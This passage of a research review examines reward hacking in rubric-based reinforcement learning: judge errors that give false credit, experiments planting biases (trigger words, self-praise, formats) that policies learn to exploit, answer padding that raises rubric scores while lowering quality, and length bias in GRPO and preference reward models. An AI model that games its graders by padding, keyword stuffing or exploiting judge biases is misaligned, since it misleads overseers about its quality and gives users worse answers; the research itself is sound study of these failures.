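The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave a point that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about the requirement the training judge failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the cases into six types. The examples in the table are illustrations based on the acidosis rubric, not cases from the study.

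| What the judge accepted | Share | The criterion asks the answer to | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of a compound requirement | 32.9% | show the steps to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | stops at 780 mEq |
| Too few items | 3.1% | use the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and HCO3 | mentions only weight and pH |
| A claim that the answer only implies | 17.9% | note that −40 mEq/L indicates severe acidosis | says to start treatment at once |
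| A statement without its required reason | 16.6% | explain why the first correction is only partial | says to replace only part at first |
| A related concept | 8.3% | apply the base-deficit formula | estimates the dose from the bicarbonate level |
| The right topic | 21.1% | recommend about 150 mEq over four hours | discusses early bicarbonate dosing but gives no dose |

Mahmoud and colleagues group the types into three pairs, in the order of the table: partial satisfaction of compound criteria (36.0%), implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%) and imprecise matching (29.4%). The label "surface pattern matching", which Shan and Shao apply to all of them, doesn't fit every type. Accepting text because it is on the right topic rewards keyword coverage, since an answer can earn the point by naming relevant things without saying anything definite about them. Accepting a related concept does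 so to a lesser extent. An implied claim can earn credit without any keyword, because the judge supplies the missing statement.

The remaining types, which make up just over half of the cases, reward brief mentions. An answer gets full credit even though it meets only half of a requirement, lists too few items or makes a recommendation without giving the reason. This makes p in the break-even condition almost as high for a passing mention as for a full explanation. A policy with a limited number of tokens therefore scores higher by starting another point than by finishing the current one, and its answers can look much like keyword stuffing even if the judge was not matching keywords.

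The grading prompt addressed the most common of these errors by telling every judge to mark a criterion as met only if the answer met all its parts, but judges still accepted one part in about a third of the cases. The prompt made an exception for lists that start with "such as", "for example" or "including", where one item is enough. On those criteria, even a judge that follows its instructions can award the point for a single keyword. The panel followed the same rule, so the exploitation rate does not count such points.

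GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this to mean that the errors come from limits of rubric grading in general, rather than from one model's weaknesses.

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human verdicts about research reports and the logs of coding agents. On a measure where guessing scores 50, the best model reached 94.7 on the reports and 89.4 on the logs, close to the human annotators' 94.5 and 90.5. The leading models still tended to judge a criterion fully met on fragments of evidence, even though Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. These models also made the opposite mistake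 of demanding things that the criterion did not ask for.

But the leading models Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely made these mistakes in the same places. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on the reports and 21% on the logs. Judges seem to make the same kinds of error, but mostly in different places, which helps explain why a policy can earn points from its training judge that a panel of other models would not give.

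Changing how a judge works has mixed effects. Peng and colleagues told judges to credit a criterion only when the text met it explicitly and completely. GPT-OSS-120B then gained 8.5 points on the coding logs but lost 2.6 on the reports. Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge on both tasks, lost points on both.

Grading one criterion at a time looks more promising. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on whether answers had followed instructions. When GPT-4.1 gave its reasons before each verdict, it scored 82% with a separate call for each criterion and 70% with the whole list in one call. Without reasons, it scored 75% and 63%. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges gave reasons first but graded the whole rubric in one call. This may have reduced their accuracy only slightly, because in a check on medical answers, separate calls changed agreement with the experts by less than 1.5 points.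 Pan and colleagues chose criteria on which strong judges had disagreed, so their test probably leaves more room for improvement than an ordinary rubric does.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In the runs described so far, the judge's errors were its own, and researchers could identify them only afterwards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted an error themselves and watched for the policy to find it. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the reward from two judges:

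training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

CHERRL uses two judges. One grades the answer against the rubric and returns the clean score. The other checks only for a planted feature and returns a bonus of 1 if it is present and 0 otherwise. An answer with a clean score of 0.5 and the feature earns 1.0, as much as a perfect answer without it. Because CHERRL records the two parts separately, the researchers can see which one is raising the reward. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy was Qwen3-4B. In a spot check, the clean scores differed from the grades of two of the paper's authors by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

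Wang and colleagues planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias rewarded words like "empower" on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and closing phrases with "feel free" on HealthBench. The other three rewarded blessing phrases (tone), praise of the answer itself, and a fixed structure (format).

They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two signals had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contained the feature. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and reported the most common result and the full range.

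| Task | Planted bias | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Format | did not appear | – |
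| VerInstruct | Tone | did not appear | – |

In the six runs with exploitation, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. A planted lexical bias, which favoured a few words, was enough to lower scores. On HealthBench, the policy trained with this bias scored 44.4, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before training. On IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, the VerInstruct policy with the lexical bias scored 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7.

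The odds ratio is Wang and colleagues' explanation for why the policy finds some biases sooner. It measures whether good answers already tend to contain the feature early in training, before the policy exploits it:

odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

An answer counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. Suppose the feature appears in 20 of 100 successful answers and 10 of 100 unsuccessful ones. The odds ratio is then 20/80 divided by 10/90, or 2.25. Because the update reinforces everything in a good answer, training on the clean score alone would make the feature more common, which would give the bonus more examples to act on. If the ratio is below 1, training for quality makes the feature less common, and the policy takes longer to find it.

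Within each task, the policy began exploiting a bias later when its ratio was lower, but there are only three runs per task and the pattern is weaker across tasks. The lexical bias on VerInstruct has the highest ratio, yet the policy exploited two HealthBench biases sooner. The ratio also depends on when it is measured. The table covers the first 60 steps. Over the first 30, the ratio is 1.01 for format on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical bias on HealthBench, although the policy began to exploit the lexical bias 210 steps earlier.

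How often the feature occurs by chance probably matters too. A bonus affects the update only if some answers in a rollout group have the feature and others don't. If 1% of answers have it, about 15% of groups of 16 include at least one such answer. If only 0.1% do, the figure falls to 1.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that two runs showed no exploitation because a blessing is rare in an instruction-following task, as is a rigid format in medical advice. They suspect that longer training would have uncovered both biases but did not test this.

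Larger bonuses also led to earlier exploitation of the lexical bias on HealthBench, which began at step 133 with a multiplier of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. Once the policy had found a bias, how fast it spread seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce the feature. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the favoured words every time but the required format in only 66% of attempts. With the format bias, the share of answers with the feature took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

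CHERRL did not test length itself, since none of its planted biases rewarded longer answers. A "clean" score is only a score without the added bonus, so it would still include any length bias in Qwen3.5-27B. In the lexical runs, the same phrase earned the bonus on every prompt of a task, so the policy could earn it with a few extra words. But in ordinary rubric training the rubric changes with each prompt, so the policy has to guess at keywords, which takes more text.

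## What rubric training does to answers

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B removed most of the false credit. The answers still grew much longer during training, and judges that did not see the rubric rated them below the model's answers from before training.

### Opposite verdicts on the same answers

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final answers to 500 medical prompts from the policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with those from the same model before training. The three panel models judged each pair in two ways. With the rubric, they graded both answers criterion by criterion. Without it, they saw only the question and the two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and added an overall rating. They rated each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first answer.

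The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On 432 prompts, there was a majority winner both with and without the rubric. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of those prompts (70%), and the opposite happened on 8.

| Rating without the rubric (1–7) | Before training | After training | Change |
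|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Completeness was the only rating that rose, while conciseness fell by nearly half the rating scale. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Each of the three judge models separately preferred the untrained model's answers on 68% to 73% of prompts, so the result does not depend on one unusual judge.

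The other training runs show the same direction.

| Domain | Training judge | Growth in answer length | Change in overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 4.1-fold | −2.26 |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 2.8-fold | −0.95 |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 2.4-fold | −1.65 |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 1.6-fold | −0.31 |

(The second row has −0.95 instead of −1.02, probably because only GPT-5.4 rated all four runs.) Within each domain, training under the weaker judge led to longer answers and a larger loss of quality. But the science policy trained under GPT-4o-mini lost more quality than the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B, even though its answers grew less, so length alone does not predict the loss. The 4.1-fold growth might also have been larger without the 2,000-token limit on answers. That limit is perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, and the answers averaged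 about 8,500 characters, so many were probably close to it.

### What the rubrics paid for

False credit can't be the main reason for this conflict, because the panel models preferred the trained policy even when they applied the rubric themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had a language model sort 12,956 rubric criteria from 500 prompts by what each one required, and compared how often answers met them before and after training.

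| The criterion requires the answer to | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| List several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Mention a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Follow a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
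| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** |
| Contain no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Keep some specified thing out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fitted neither group. Mahmoud and colleagues propose that this imbalance explains the conflict between the judges, because the reward deducted little for padding, drift or errors.

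The absence criteria were a weak deterrent. Before training, they contributed about 4.4 points out of 100 to the average reward (8.6% of the weight, met 51.6% of the time). The gains on presence criteria added about 13.4 points. A policy that made those gains but failed every absence criterion would still have scored about 9 points higher than before training.

The largest gains also came on disclaimers and topic mentions, which are the easiest text to write. Disclaimers carry only a twelfth of the weight but account for more than a fifth of the total rise in reward. But judges without the rubric did not rate the answers any safer, which suggests that most of the added advice to see a doctor was boilerplate. The baseline runs in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also drifted towards template-like answers late in training.

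Boilerplate still accounts for the smaller part of the rise. Criteria requiring a specific fact account for almost half of it, about 6 points out of 13.5, and some of those facts were presumably worth adding. The completeness rating, which was given without reference to the rubric, rose by a full point, which also suggests that some of the additions were useful.

### More claims, and more false ones

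If the rubric rewards extra content, answers should contain more claims as they meet more presence criteria, and some of those claims will be false. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this by counting the total claims and the false claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training.

Pooling answers from different prompts gives a misleading result. Suppose that on an easy prompt, the policy meets 60% of the rubric with one false claim early in training, and 70% with two false claims later. On a hard prompt, it goes from 20% with five false claims to 30% with six. Across all four answers, higher rubric scores go with fewer false claims, because the easy prompt has both. Yet on each prompt, the score and the number of false claims rose together. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Subtracting each prompt's average from its figures corrects for it by leaving only the changes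 within each prompt.

| Correlation within prompts | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of false claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are false | −0.01 | −0.12 |

The correlations with length use all 500 prompts. These numbers fit the proposed explanation, but they are weaker support for it than they look. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not changes over the course of training. Any two quantities that both rise during training will then correlate, just as a child's height and vocabulary do. Answer length and the share of presence criteria met both rose. The share of absence criteria met hardly changed, so it was unlikely to correlate with anything that rose. A better test would compare several answers to the same prompt from the same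 point in training, because training time could not then produce the correlation.

The bottom row of the table affects how to interpret the factual ratings. Answers that met more presence criteria contained more false claims because they contained more claims, and the share of claims that were false did not vary with the number of criteria met. But the rating scale for factual correctness counted errors: 7 for none that the judge could detect, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer with 10 claims, one of them false, would get a 5, while an answer with 30 claims, three of them false, would get a 3 despite being equally accurate per claim. The fall of 0.85 in factual correctness could therefore come from the model making more claims, so it isn't evidence that training made individual statements less reliable. The additional errors still matter, because a patient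 may act on any of them.

### The same policy on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis with HealthBench, using checkpoints of the same medical policy. This tests whether the pattern holds for other prompts and criteria, but not whether another training run would produce it.

The pattern carries over in a milder form. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The share of presence criteria met rose from 40.6% to 49.3%, while the share of absence criteria met stayed at about 71%. When the judges rated answers without the rubric, their ratings rose by 0.84 for completeness but fell by 1.38 for conciseness, 0.42 for factual correctness and 0.27 for relevance. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. On the 718 prompts where judging with and without the rubric both produced a winner, the judges preferred the trained policy on 68% with the rubric, but the untrained model on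 57% without it.

Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's better balance, since absence criteria carry 22.5% of its weight. That could explain the weaker correlations with rubric scores, but not why the answers grew less or why the ratings without a rubric fell less, because HealthBench's rubrics weren't used in training or shown to the judges who gave those ratings. The prompts are a more likely reason, since HealthBench's are conversations, while the training prompts came from collections of medical reasoning and research questions.

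### How neutral is a judge without a rubric?

Calling the longer answers worse assumes that the ratings without a rubric are a fair measure of quality. The prompt for those ratings included conciseness as one of the five qualities and also listed padding as a fault under relevance. The judges had to pay special attention to false claims and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The average of the five ratings fell by 0.79, but the average of the four other than conciseness fell by only 0.26. The judges could weigh the qualities as they liked in the overall rating, so we can't tell how much of the 78.4% comes from conciseness. A reader who wants an exhaustive answer might prefer the trained policy's answers.

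*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checks this result with a different model and different judges. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics from RubricHub, the collection Mahmoud and colleagues also used, and repeated each run three times. Answers grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters, and the score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that reflects a consensus among physicians and was not used in training. Those criteria test the decision that matters most for the user, such as whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

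This is stronger evidence of harm than the ratings, because doctors wrote the standard. A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still applied it, but it agreed with doctors on these criteria about as much as the average doctor did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The same study also included blind comparisons by two judges without a rubric. The table gives the share of decided comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

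| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, two capable judges with the same instructions reached opposite conclusions about the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the more complete answers overall, even though it detected their repetition. When it checked its preferred answers for redundancy alone, at most 1% of the trained policy's passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. Whether rubric training made the science answers worse therefore depends on how much completeness matters. The medical result is firmer, since both judges preferred the untrained model, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figure varied widely between training runs. In writing, both judges preferred the trained policy.

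Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested reweighting criteria and adding penalties as a way to test their explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tried both on the medical task, along with other changes:

| Change to training | Score on physicians' criteria | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary weighted sum) | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 6,800 |
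| Critical criteria count triple, formatting and duplicates nothing | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| One added criterion: answer the question, stay in scope, suit the asker | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, but the judge gives one overall mark | 36.7 | 10,700 |

Cutting the answers by 42% hardly changed the score, so length itself did not make them fail. A policy can leave out the decision in a short answer just as easily as in a long one. The added criterion recovered about 8 of the 28 lost points, which supports the idea that missing penalties do damage, although it measures nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so some gain was to be expected. In the last row, replacing the sum with a single mark recovered more than the added criterion did, without adding a penalty or changing the rubric's wording. An imbalance between presence and absence criteria therefore seems to be only one cause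 of the loss, and scoring the criteria separately and adding up the points seems to be another.

### Rubric training that shortened answers

Rubric rewards don't always lengthen answers. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on clinical tasks and found that final answers became shorter under every reward they measured.

| Model | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 683 |
| Trained on five fixed, general criteria | 601 |
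| Trained on physicians' criteria for each prompt | 425 |
| Trained on Health-SCORE | 364 |

Health-SCORE is a list of 29 general criteria that Yang and colleagues distilled from HealthBench's rubrics. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant ones, about 11 or 12 on average. Several criteria penalise unsafe advice or prohibit invented clinical information. Under criterion 10, an answer "should not be long, redundant, verbose, or with excessive details", so padding lowers the score whenever the model selects that criterion.

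Criterion 10 can't be the whole explanation, because training on the physicians' own criteria shortened answers nearly as much. The tasks probably mattered too. Yang and colleagues trained on HealthBench's health data tasks, many of which ask the model to reorganise information the user has supplied, so most additions are errors. In one example, a user wants a few facts about a child's ear infection turned into a SOAP note, a standard format for clinical records. The untrained model's note describes examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, and adds advice on pain relief. The trained model's note lists only the given facts. It scored 0.82, compared with −0.25 for the longer note.

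Another difference is that Yang and colleagues put the selected criteria into the policy's own prompt during training, while the policy of Mahmoud and colleagues had to infer them. The prompt also included an explicit instruction to be brief, so some of the shortening may come from the prompt and not from the reward. Yang and colleagues' models also had more to cut, since their answers started at 683 tokens, compared with roughly 450 for the model of Mahmoud and colleagues (if a token averages four to five characters).

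All these conditions changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Yang and colleagues also caution that short answers don't rule out exploitation, since a policy can learn to use stock phrases or unnecessary disclaimers without writing more.

A smaller experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) trained on instruction-following tasks, using expert-written rubrics with about seven criteria per prompt. The average answer to 81 test prompts fell from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the number of perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. During training, however, answer length showed no trend over 50 steps, and the policy changed very little. Because the test set was so small, the drop may be partly chance, but there is no sign of the growth that Mahmoud and colleagues saw.

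### The optimiser as a rival cause

Answers can also grow because of the training algorithm. In the original form of GRPO, the update averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over the group. Leaving out the cap on each update, the objective is

objective = average over answers of [ (1 ÷ answer length) × sum over tokens of (advantage × probability ratio) ]

The probability ratio compares a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Because of the division by length, each token's share of the update is the answer's advantage divided by its number of tokens. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that this penalizes each token of a bad answer less when the answer is longer. They proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). It divides by the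 same constant for every answer and doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The table uses a constant of 1,000 and the same advantages for both methods, to isolate the effect of length.

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Bad, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Good, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 | +0.001 |
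| Good, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Under GRPO, a long bad answer receives only a fifth of the penalty per token that a short one does, so the policy learns to write longer bad answers. Among good answers, short ones are reinforced more strongly.

Liu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising, but only under GRPO did they keep growing after the reward had begun to level off. Wrong answers were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO. The reward didn't use a list of criteria, so the incentives of a rubric can't explain this growth. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older algorithm.

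The division's effect is less clear under a rubric reward. A "bad" answer is one that scores below its group's average, and is often a short one that missed some points. The division then strengthens the push away from short answers but weakens the push towards long ones, and the formula alone does not determine which effect is larger. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that good and bad answers roughly balance in GRPO, so the bias has little effect on training.

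Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards may also make answers longer. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) trained models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and traced the early growth in answer length to the updates that suppress low-scoring answers. The division made those updates up to 20 times larger because the rewards in a group differed very little. Rewards often differ little under rubrics too, so the same thing could happen there, though nobody has shown that it does.

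Neither effect easily explains why the results differ so much between rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues used identical GRPO settings for all their main runs, but medical answers grew 4.1-fold under one judge and 2.8-fold under the other. They did only one run per judge, so chance may explain part of that gap. Yang and colleagues also used GRPO, and their answers shrank by amounts that depended on the criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers collapsed to almost nothing when GRPO rewarded only the outcome, and grew without limit under a rubric-based reward after the researchers removed its length penalty.

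The reward therefore strongly influences whether answers grow or shrink. The experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues don't show how much of the growth came from the optimiser. They describe their algorithm as standard GRPO, which in its original form includes both divisions. The optimiser's share is also unknown in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which varied the reward but kept the optimiser fixed. Medical answers in that study more than tripled in length under every way of combining the criteria. Measuring the optimiser's share would require running both GRPO and Dr. GRPO with the same rubrics and judge, which none of these studies did.

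## Length bias in reward models learned from preferences

Answers also grew longer before developers trained on rubrics, when the usual grader was a reward model that had learned from people's choices between two answers. People often choose the longer one, so the reward model may learn to reward length itself, even though it has no list of criteria for an extra sentence to meet.

### How length enters the score

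Training relies on a statistical assumption called the Bradley–Terry model: the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss for one pair, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

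The loss depends on which answer the person chose, but not on why. Suppose the score contains a term b × length, alongside whatever the model has learned about quality. Differentiating the loss shows that each pair changes b in proportion to

[1 − σ(score difference)] × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer)

The factor in square brackets is the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice. At the start of training it is about 0.5 for every pair, so b rises if preferred answers are longer on average. They are usually slightly longer. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 79.6 tokens for preferred and 75.7 for rejected answers in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and 37.9 and 35.2 in a set of Reddit summaries.

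As the model learns to recognise quality, it becomes confident about some pairs, and those pairs stop affecting b. The pairs it cannot judge by their content continue to raise or lower b. Length is therefore most useful to a model that judges content poorly, because length is easier to detect than correctness.

People may have preferred the longer answers because those were more complete, so a positive b does not prove that they like padding. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as a confounding factor, since it can accompany the qualities people are judging and can also sway their judgement directly. The reward model's loss treats both cases alike.

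### Reward gains that came from length

Shen and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on the helpful-and-harmless data, scored 4,000 answers with it, and found that scores rose strongly with length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers.

The experiments used Llama-7B models, the PPO algorithm and three datasets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people chose between pairs of long answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question on Stack Exchange was the one with more upvotes. RLCD consists of synthetic dialogues in which a model was instructed to write the worse answer, for example by being told to be unhelpful.

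| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

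Singhal and colleagues obtained the fourth row by sorting answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and comparing the rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose that short answers score 1.0 before training and 1.1 afterwards, while long ones go from 3.0 to 3.1. If the share of long answers rises from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 1.4 to 2.7. Answers of a given length improved by 0.1, so about 8% of the total gain of 1.3 is independent of length.

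The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which kept answers shorter. The share was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD. Stack's share may be higher because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

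For the last row of the table, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ target − 1|

The reward peaks at a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language models judged the trained policies against the model before training, so 50% means no improvement. The formula reproduced three quarters of the gain on WebGPT and all of it on Stack and RLCD.

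These annotators may favour long answers, but that does not fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training for length therefore changed the content of the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. Without the penalty, the win rate on WebGPT was 53%. The experiment casts doubt on how much the reward models had learned beyond length, but it doesn't show that the added text was worthless.

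A slight imbalance in the data produced a strong bias in the reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. The correlation was strongest on WebGPT, even though its data had the weakest preference for longer answers. The WebGPT reward model was also the least accurate, matching human preferences on only 61.5% of pairs, which fits the idea that a model relies on length when it cannot evaluate content.

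Singhal and colleagues found more evidence of length bias by following individual preference pairs through training. The reward models stayed unsure about most pairs. When they were confident, they usually favored the longer answer, both when they agreed with the person's choice and when they didn't.

Balancing the preference data by length worked on one of three datasets. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at every difference in length. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.09, and the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than before training and beat the policy trained without balancing in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

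The bias also depends on which preference the reward model learns. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to recognise harmless answers. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, presumably because refusals are short, and training a language model with it did not make answers longer.

### Length bias without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model or sampled answers. It puts an implicit reward into the pairwise loss:

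implicit reward = β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the original model)

The constant β controls how far the policy may move from the original model. Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way on the dialogues and the summaries. On average, its answers were about twice as long as both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. In one run, answers almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, but length kept growing.

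The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers that the trained policy wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that the bias appears when a reward is applied to text unlike its training data. If so, a reward model can look unbiased on held-out comparisons and still favour length once it is used to train a policy.

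However, part of this correlation may arise because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. When the policy itself wrote the answer, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the policy tends to choose tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the original model does. Longer answers therefore have larger sums on average, even if the policy doesn't favor length. An ordinary reward model doesn't have this problem because it gives one score for the whole answer.

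### Reward models in 2026

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three Skywork models and one from the Allen Institute for AI are recent and score near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. The fifth is older and based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The test used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened and stay correct. For each problem, a language model generated a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and a padded version of the correct one (about 480 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct one is padded.

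| Reward model | Picks the concise correct answer | Picks the padded correct answer | Correlation with length, RewardBench 2 | Correlation with length, same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 | −0.06 |

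DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the lengths were similar, but it picked the correct answer five times out of six when that answer was longer. The four newer models made the opposite error and often preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this error to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

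Padding might also have introduced mistakes that deserved a lower score. To check whether length was responsible, one can remove it from the reward model's internal representation. The model turns each answer into a vector h, a long list of numbers, and computes the score from it. Fein and colleagues averaged the vectors of padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they removed from every answer:

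corrected vector = h − (p · h) × p

After the correction, the AllenAI model picked the padded correct answer 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and Skywork-Qwen-8B picked it 81.4% of the time, up from 71.0%. Length therefore explains most of the drop for these two models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the change was too small to be conclusive. DeBERTa's rate fell to 46.6%, so its success with padded answers had come from length.

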